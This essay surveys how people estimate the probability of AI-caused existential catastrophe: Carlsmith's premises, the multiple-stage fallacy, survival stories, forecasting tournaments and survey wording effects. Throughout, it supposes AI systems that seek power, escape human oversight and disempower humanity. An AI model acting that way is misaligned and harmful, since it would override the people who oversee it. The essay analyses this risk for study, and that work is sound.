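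In 2023 the company Good Judgment put the premises to a group of superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that they gave the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than his values, and the last three 25%, 5% and 40%, all much lower. Their overall estimate was 1%. Their values make it twice as likely as Carlsmith's do that people will face strong incentives to build APS systems that are hard to align (42% against 21%), but they doubted that the consequences would be so bad. Carlsmith didn't move his estimates far towards theirs, partly because he considered premise 6 a question of ethics more than forecasting.

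Splitting the argument also lets people look for evidence on one part at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides it into four parts: that some AI systems will be capable enough to pose the risk, that some of these will have goals that conflict with human ones, that these will seek power, and that this will end in catastrophe. An experiment on power-seeking may provide a good deal of evidence about the third part, even if it provides little about p(doom) as a whole.

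### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith warned that the number of premises might lower the final probability. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each additional premise tends to lower the product. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can give a three-premise argument at most 51%, a six-premise argument 26% and a ten-premise argument 11%.

Yudkowsky had named this mistake in 2016, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination. Yudkowsky allowed that a low estimate in 2015 might have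 been reasonable, but he thought Silver had probably pictured the Trump of 2015 in the final stages, though only a much stronger candidate could have reached them.

Yudkowsky described three errors that often occur together:

- People don't condition on the earlier stages. Even those who know that they should are apt to change their minds too little, because imagining a surprise has less effect than living through one.
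- They treat every stage as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome.
- They avoid extreme probabilities. The market's 74% implies something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident if anybody had said it without the market's support.

Carlsmith conditioned on earlier premises and explained how, but it is harder to judge whether he lowered his confidence enough. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, then companies, regulators and the systems' own designers have failed to prevent it despite having every reason to try. That should lower confidence in their ability to handle the next failure. Carlsmith thought things would look "dire" by then, but he still gave humanity a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment.

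As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also phrased the premises positively, as ways for things to go well. He didn't think these checks proved much, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The other respondents provide some better evidence, which suggests that longer chains of premises give lower estimates. Kokotajlo's values for the premises multiply to 44%, but his total was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% for the whole argument. In separate questions they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Those two numbers multiply to 2.4%, though for a different definition of AI and a much longer period. The product of several medians need not equal the median of each forecaster's product,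 so some of the gap in the superforecasters' numbers may come from using medians.

Besides the argument's length, Soares objected that Carlsmith asks how many things must go wrong for humanity to lose control, when Soares thought many things must go right for it to survive. Lifland similarly complained, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that the report is framed around avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. He thought this framing might lead Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers to underestimate the risk.

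The same problem arises when the argument is turned round to list the problems humanity must solve. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and a questioner, Simplicia. Doomimir argues that if two dozen things change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, people won't solve every resulting problem on the first try. Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again. She has a point. If humanity had a 95% chance of solving each of 24 problems, and the problems were independent, it would have only a 29% chance of solving them all, but if they have a common solution, the chance could be far higher. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the equivalent mistake in addition, in which a person who lists many separate routes to an outcome, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, can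 make almost anything look likely.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky had also accused of the fallacy, defended multiplying probabilities. He had multiplied dozens of them to estimate the chances that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He replied that he had conditioned each probability on the earlier steps, that he knew of only one likely route to success, and that he would like to see more examples of the method in use before anybody called it a fallacy. One reader was only partly convinced. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. The reader argued that if they did, it would probably be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds at nearly every later step. The reader thought hardly anyone could make that adjustment correctly across some thirty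 steps.

Carlsmith answered that a shorter argument can mislead too. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions, and someone who forecasts the conclusion directly may overlook how many it requires.

### Routes that the premises leave out

Even if all six values were right, the product would be a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith pointed out that someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, and that systems without all three APS properties might also seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, which is one reason Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario but 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition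 moves some of the risk into another category, and that readers may take the smaller number as reassurance.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing routes. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over decision-making (p₂), that its goals are misaligned (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). Doom can come through either of the last two, so

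p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or 18.75%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, but gives takeover and misalignment 30% each and p₄ 50%, gets 9% + 10.5%, or 19.5%. Growiec and Prettner made up these values to illustrate their point that the two positions imply very different futures for the economy and human welfare, despite nearly equal totals.

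### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that this is only the chance of disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in that case, the second term is one in a million, which is far larger than the report's own estimate. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a model which implies that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the same scrutiny as those in top journals.

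This is a serious problem for Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million. A 1% chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, would add a probability of one in ten thousand, 500 times his total. Very high estimates have the same weakness. If there is a 1% chance that the case for near-certain doom is flawed, and an even chance of survival if it is, the probability of doom can be at most 99.5%.

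Carlsmith's 5% is more robust, because a small chance of error barely affects a moderate probability. But a six-premise argument about the next fifty years surely has more than a small chance of error. If that chance is 30%, a 1% risk when the argument fails lowers the total to 3.8%, and a 20% risk raises it to 9.5%. The formula doesn't show which risk is right. Carlsmith had tried to allow for some error in the probabilities he chose, since he thought that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and knew that his friends and colleagues were unusually worried about AI.

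### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The dispute over stages returned after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He listed five things that could prevent it, each conditional on the earlier ones failing:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
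- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- Researchers find better alignment methods in time (70%).
- AI systems cause alarming near misses, and people shut them down (60%).
- Superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Doom requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026. Bentham's Bulldog still considered this a dreadful risk and wanted the world to do much more about it.

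Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge, and replied that he had conditioned on the earlier stages and that people also err by failing to multiply when they should. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but thought that saying "conditional on the earlier stages" doesn't guarantee that a person has actually conditioned on them.

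His best evidence is the overlap between the two stages about alignment. By the third stage, ordinary training has already failed. Yet among his reasons for optimism at that stage, Bentham's Bulldog lists the use of reinforcement learning to direct an AI's drives, which is a large part of ordinary training. Harms suggested merging the stages. Two chances of 70% are equivalent to a single 91% chance that some alignment method works, and it is doubtful that Bentham's Bulldog would have given 91% if he had faced the question once. At 75%, his total would be 7.2%. (Harms later acknowledged that he might have read the stage about ordinary training too narrowly, in which case part of his criticism fails.)

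Harms also found that the fourth stage contains several steps that must all happen. For near misses to save humanity, an AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance that near misses save humanity is 33% rather than 60%, and the total risk rises from 2.6% to 4.4%. Splitting a stage can therefore also raise an estimate of doom, if the stage is one that protects people.

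To show how arbitrary the method can be, Harms imagined dividing the next century into years and giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. The chance of doom over the century would then be 63%, even though no one had thought about any particular year. He would keep just two stages, whether people build superintelligence and whether things turn out fine if they do.

Harms's proposal would also separate a prediction about policy from a prediction about technology. Bentham's Bulldog counted a global ban among the reasons superintelligence might never exist, so the prospect of a ban lowered his p(doom). Harms wants a ban because he thinks superintelligence would be lethal without one. He called "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low" a bad take and said it showed the problem with collapsing everything into one vague number.

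### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also estimate doom from the ways in which humanity might escape it. They think that critics of AI risk have had an easy time picking holes in stories of destruction, and ask them to defend a story of survival instead. There are four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
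- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have destructive goals.

Each story has its own difficulty. The large amounts of money and talent going into AI make a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but every country and company would gain by breaking it. AI systems may compete with people for resources, and no safety mechanism is perfectly reliable. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and they count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom.

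They compare the stories to four coins that humanity tosses one at a time until one lands heads. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. The probability of doom is therefore the product of the four stories' chances of failing, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed.

| Chance that each story saves humanity, if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
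|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Doom** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their probabilities for each story differ by only a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable, given the difficulties, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working to keep the chance of doom at or below 5%.

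The paper also contains a small calculation error of the kind Ord and colleagues warn about. For a person who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, it lists the probability of doom as roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

Starting from survival puts more of the burden of argument on optimists, but the arithmetic still favours them, because each additional survival story is another chance to escape and can only lower the estimate of doom. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true, adding a fifth would cut the estimate from 6.25% to 3.1%. Soares's objection to Carlsmith also applies here. If survival needs several of these things to go right together, they shouldn't be modelled as four separate chances of rescue.

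One story can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, no one bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. In this example, better oversight reduces the chance of a cultural plateau. Anyone filling in the table would have to decide whether the oversight they are counting on also prevents the ban.

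## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: how the wording of a question changes the answer

Christiano's method of separating outcomes and Carlsmith's method of separating steps both assume that people have a fairly settled probability to report. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, has produced some of the strongest evidence that many people don't have one. The institute asked a group of college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. When it asked again in a different format, the median was 1 in 30 million.

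### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the graduates for comparison with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, other specific threats, or existential risk in general. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says both groups have "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The tournament had 59 questions. Participants gave written reasons for their forecasts and could win prizes for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

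The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's summary of its arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. For the extinction questions, the organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

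These were the median estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction:

| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

How far apart the two groups were depends on the date. It also depends on the outcome. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the medians were 2.13% and 12%, a ratio of less than six. A condition matters too. In a separate survey the superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AGI or something equally transformative arrived by 2070. None of these differences is a sign of confusion, because the questions really are different. (The drop from 0.38% to 0.225% is harder to explain, since the question was much the same. Perhaps not everybody answered twice.)

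Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially moved the other in months of debate, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if forecasters sift evidence as probability theory recommends, but less so if people mainly look for support for what they already think. A superforecaster who took part blamed the lack of persuasion on a discussion spread too thinly over 59 questions. He thought a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, should have taken up most of the time. He also recalled a colleague who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causes, but became less sure of this after he pointed out existing research.

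The two groups of forecasters did about equally well on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so we can't tell from their records which group to believe.

### Percentages and odds

The public survey covered 912 college graduates. When the institute asked them for percentages, their median answers were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The experts' medians in the tournament were close to these, at 6% and 3%.

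In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed respondents from the same sample ten events with known odds. Among them were a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. (At least one later blog post gives 1 in 30 million as the figure for all causes.)

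The estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The lower figure makes AI a hundred times less likely to wipe out humanity this century than lightning is to kill any given person. With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 30 million to about 270. A government would have to treat AI as an emergency if it believed the higher estimate, but would save more lives through small road safety improvements if it believed the lower one.

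The answer format may have caused the drop. People usually see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where most of the numbers lie between 5 and 95, and see odds of "1 in X" in lotteries. Someone who only wants to express "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other. One critic of the tournament observed that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one, though they are the same number.

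The examples may also have caused it. Somebody who has just read about lightning and newborn presidents has those numbers in mind, and may place extinction near them. Psychologists call this anchoring. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. For extinction caused by AI, its results fill only two of the four cells that a proper comparison needs:

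| | Without rare-event examples | With rare-event examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 2% | not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | not tested | 1 in 30 million |

A reader of the report proposed testing the missing combinations of format and examples. Some respondents would see the same rare events written as percentages, with 0.0003% for lightning. Others would answer in odds after seeing familiar examples, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If answers stayed near 2% whenever people used percentages, the format would explain the difference. If answers fell whenever people saw rare events, the examples would explain it. It would also help to ask some people in the new format only, because the odds always came later in the institute's design, and people who hear the same question twice may suspect that their first answer was wrong.

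### Whether experts would shift too

An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that the effect probably mattered less for the tournament's participants. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, so the format would have influenced them less, and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public.

The critic agreed about the direction but was not reassured. An effect of nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) could shrink a great deal and still matter. If a change of format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, everything the employee said would be true and the published medians would still be meaningless. People often cite a median expert estimate of a few per cent as a reason to take AI risk seriously. The critic wondered whether they would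 now be citing 1 in 50,000 if the answer box had been different.

The tournament's materials give some grounds for this suspicion. The background notes on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, and four of them were exactly 5%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, thought many others had treated Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's estimate as the highest respectable estimates and had not wanted to go above them. Another guessed that about an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's method with their own numbers. But the superforecasters, at least, were willing to give very small probabilities after reading the same notes. They put the risk at 0.38%, and their median for 2030 was one in a million.

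The fullest reply comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the research group whose table of estimates appeared earlier. Grace has led a series of large surveys of AI researchers, who have given a median of at least 5% for extinction or something similar each time. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, she knew of only one occasion on which anybody had observed the effect, and gave several reasons to doubt that it undermines her results:

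- A researcher whose real guess was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how they would get to 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or 50%. If 5% really means almost nothing, it is unclear what those answers mean.
- Researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines have presumably come across other rare events to compare them with, yet they give similar or somewhat higher numbers than researchers who have thought little.
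- Even if the effect is real, nobody has shown that the answers in odds are more reliable than the answers in percentages.

The first of these is weaker than it looks, because the graduates did what Grace finds hard to imagine. Their median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. They may have had no number in mind and produced one to suit the question, whereas her argument assumes that people have a tiny number in mind and round it badly. Her point about researchers who have thought harder is stronger, though people who were already worried are also more likely to spend time on the subject. Her last point seems right, and it counts against using the experiment to show that the true risk is negligible.

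The change of format has not been tested on experts, but it would probably shift their estimates by less than a factor of 600,000. A factor of ten would not be surprising, and that is larger than the gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates for 2100.

### Disagreement within each group

The tournament's medians also don't show how much people with the same credentials disagreed. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance of AI extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Half of the estimates were below 0.38%, and these differed from one another by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad's 0.00002%, the lowest total in the table of Carlsmith's reviewers, would not have been in the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' estimates.

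The 29 AI experts gave higher answers that were closer together. Apart from two outliers, their answers were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. They agreed much less about 2030, for which their answers ranged over about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 specialists in existential risk as a whole agreed most with one another. Their answers for 2100 included no real outliers but still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

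Counting orders of magnitude makes some of this disagreement look more important than it is. Two people who put the chance of extinction at one in a million and one in a trillion are a million-fold apart, but they would probably vote for the same AI policy. Two experts at 1% and 60% would want very different policies, although their estimates are only sixty-fold apart. For most practical purposes, then, the serious disagreement was among the AI experts, even though the superforecasters' answers look far more scattered.

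Carelessness probably explains part of the spread in forecasts. Participants remembered teammates who gave something a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who estimated that fewer than a hundred more humans would ever live. The choice of participants explains some of the gap between groups. Among the experts, 42% had attended effective altruism meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated extinction as a leading concern.

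### What researchers answer when the wording changes

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. It randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Differences between the answers to the three versions should therefore come from the wording or from chance.

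| What causes the outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from an inability to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than all kinds together, but the median estimate for it is twice as high. A plausible reason is that mentioning loss of control helps people picture how extinction would happen, which makes it feel more likely. The medians may exaggerate the effect, since the means differ by only a fifth. People like round numbers, and when many answers are 5% and many are 10%, a slight change of opinion can move the median from one to the other.

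The same survey contains a larger inconsistency about dates. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the two dates should be almost the same. Any p(doom) with a deadline depends on when machines reach this level of ability.

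Grace admits that experts' predictions are inconsistent across wordings, so she asks questions in several ways. She is reassured that the extinction medians change little. A different question, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as human extinction, also got a median of 5%. She is less sure what the respondents to that question had in mind. Some commented that they were thinking of disasters other than extinction, so it may be misleading to report 5% as the risk that everyone dies.

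Some researchers object to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complains that many are "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some tell respondents to assume that somebody will build a machine that can beat people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, later regretted taking part in the survey. Dietterich is right that the question on extremely bad outcomes assumed such machines, but the three questions in the table did not, and the answers were much the same. His broader objection, that asking how much to worry is no substitute for a careful analysis of the risk, applies to all of these questions.

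A team at University College London avoided probabilities altogether and asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" As the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains, the team wanted to learn how researchers see the risks, and didn't expect the answers to predict anything. Existential threats did not dominate the replies. This is easy to reconcile with Grace's result, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud or surveillance. But it does mean that a respondent's 5% may be the answer to a question they would not have raised themselves. (Only 4% of the researchers that the London team contacted replied, compared with 15% for AI Impacts.)

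### The newer surveys

Recent surveys have mostly moved away from asking one undated question about extinction, and their results depend heavily on the threshold the organisers choose. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. Catastrophic here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including cyberattacks and weapons, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power.

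The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the same people's forecasts for a high threshold of harm and a low one. For the low one, the panel estimated in May and June 2026 how likely it was that an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage would occur by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters had been the least worried of the three groups in 2022, but here they were the most worried. Their low estimates for extinction evidently don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

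For the high bar, a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the institute asked for estimates under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
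| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Fixing the scenario supplies the kind of condition that King found missing from p(doom).

The two panels are still difficult to reconcile. The institute's experts thought that if a harmful event of the smaller kind ever happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives about 15%. In the study of 24 risks, experts gave 18 of them a chance of more than 10% each over roughly the same period. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%, even though that study requires far more deaths for an event to count. The risks surely aren't independent, and the experts in that study could count slow harms such as unemployment as well as single events. Even so, a sixfold difference is too large for either number to represent *the* expert opinion on AI disasters before 2031.

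Other organisers have asked about attitudes or policy. In one survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the general idea behind Carlsmith's worry about power-seeking AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone can favour slowing down without having a p(doom), but two people who favour it may have very different reasons and very different ideas of how much to slow down.

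The choice of respondents can affect the answer more than the wording does. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting for people who work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is five times the median for a very similar outcome in Grace's survey, and people who think the risk is tiny rarely go to such meetings.

### Before and after a talk

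On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

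One version of AI Impacts' first question added the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" and offered seven ranges to choose from. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change because the ranges are wide and most people didn't change their answers. Using the midpoint of each range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them.

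| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An hour-long event therefore moved newcomers' estimates by 12 points, whereas months of debate had moved hardly anyone's in the tournament. Estimates should respond to argument, so the shift may be a reasonable response to hearing a case for the first time, though it could also be taken as more evidence that p(doom) is unstable. Kestin and Soares favour the first reading, pointing out that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, as one would expect if they had learned something.

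The pattern partly fits learning, since people who already knew the arguments had less to learn and moved less. It also fits suggestibility, since newcomers are easier to sway and a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is right. The change in estimates counts against learning. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more. If the newcomers had only been catching up on arguments the others already knew, they should have ended up near the others, not above them. The evidence is thin, with only ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their minds.

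Probability theory offers a stricter test. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that a talk will raise her estimate to 70% and an even chance that it will lower it to 30%. Then her estimate now should be

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%.

If she is sure that she will leave the hall at 70%, she ought to say 70% before she goes in. Nobody can reasonably expect, on average, to move in a known direction. One evening can't show whether people violate this rule, because everybody heard the same talk and it may have been unusually good. It would take a series of talks, with optimists as well as pessimists on the stage. If audiences reliably moved towards whoever was speaking, their estimates would mostly be recording the last speaker they had heard. It would help to ask again after a month, too, when the social pressure of a room full of worried people has worn off. (Soares was the speaker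 as well as an author of the study, and the audience had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title.)

Some estimates vary without any new argument or evidence, as when Christiano remarked that his answer varies from day to day. Such noise is hard to measure in people, because they remember what they said yesterday. Language models that start each conversation afresh don't remember their earlier answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' first question to 241 models, five times at each available setting. For a single answer, only about half of the variation came from differences between models and settings. The rest came from the same model, at the same setting, giving different answers to the same wording. Averaging five answers removed most of this noise.

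Kauk also found that the models' estimates varied far less than people's. The middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023. He doubts that the models' estimates are independent, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Published estimates apparently anchor the models' answers as well as people's.

Averaging reduces noise because high and low answers cancel out, so Christiano could find the middle of his own range by averaging many of his answers. It doesn't remove an effect that pushes every answer the same way, so even with a sample of 912 graduates, the institute got 2% with one question and 1 in 30 million with another.

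## The tournament's later accuracy check: judging a forecast that never resolves

In most fields, people can find a bias like this by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If a weather forecaster's "10%" is too high, it will rain on fewer than a tenth of the days given that forecast, and the bias will be clear after a few hundred of them. People can't use this method to choose between the graduates' 2% and their 1 in 30 million, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

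### How scoring favours the lowest number

Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true probability of an event is p, a forecaster who says f can expect to score

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²,

which is lowest when f = p. Forecasters therefore do best by saying what they believe, provided that somebody works out the score whatever happens.

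Suppose two people forecast extinction by 2050 and the true risk is 10%:

| Forecast | Score if humanity survives | Score if humanity dies out | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0981 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The 10% forecast scores better on average, as it should, but only because of the worlds in which everyone dies and no one is left to score it. In all the others, the 1% forecast beats it by a factor of 100, and would do so even if the true risk had been 60%, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would forecast zero.

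Estimates without a deadline, such as Hinton's 10–20%, can't be checked even to this extent, since the question stays open for as long as anyone is alive. Counting survivable outcomes as doom helps less than one might expect, because an existential catastrophe is a permanent loss. No finite stretch of history can establish permanence, as *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* (2026) points out, since humanity might still recover later.

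The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that no outcome would show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. The same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain, but a weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts, which can be checked together. The objection is also weaker against very high estimates, because survival would count against them. Someone who gives extinction by 2035 a 95% chance gives survival only 5%, while someone who says 1% gives survival 99%, about twenty times as much. Survival is very weak evidence for choosing between moderate estimates, though. Someone undecided between 1% and 10% would afterwards favour 1% by only 52 to 48.

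### Bets and markets

Betting on the question produces the same bias. A prediction market sells shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and people read the price as a probability. A trader who puts extinction at 30% has no reason to buy a share that pays out only when she is dead. She would pay 99 cents for the opposite share, because she gains a cent if humanity survives and has no use for the money if it doesn't. The price of an extinction share therefore falls towards zero whatever traders believe.

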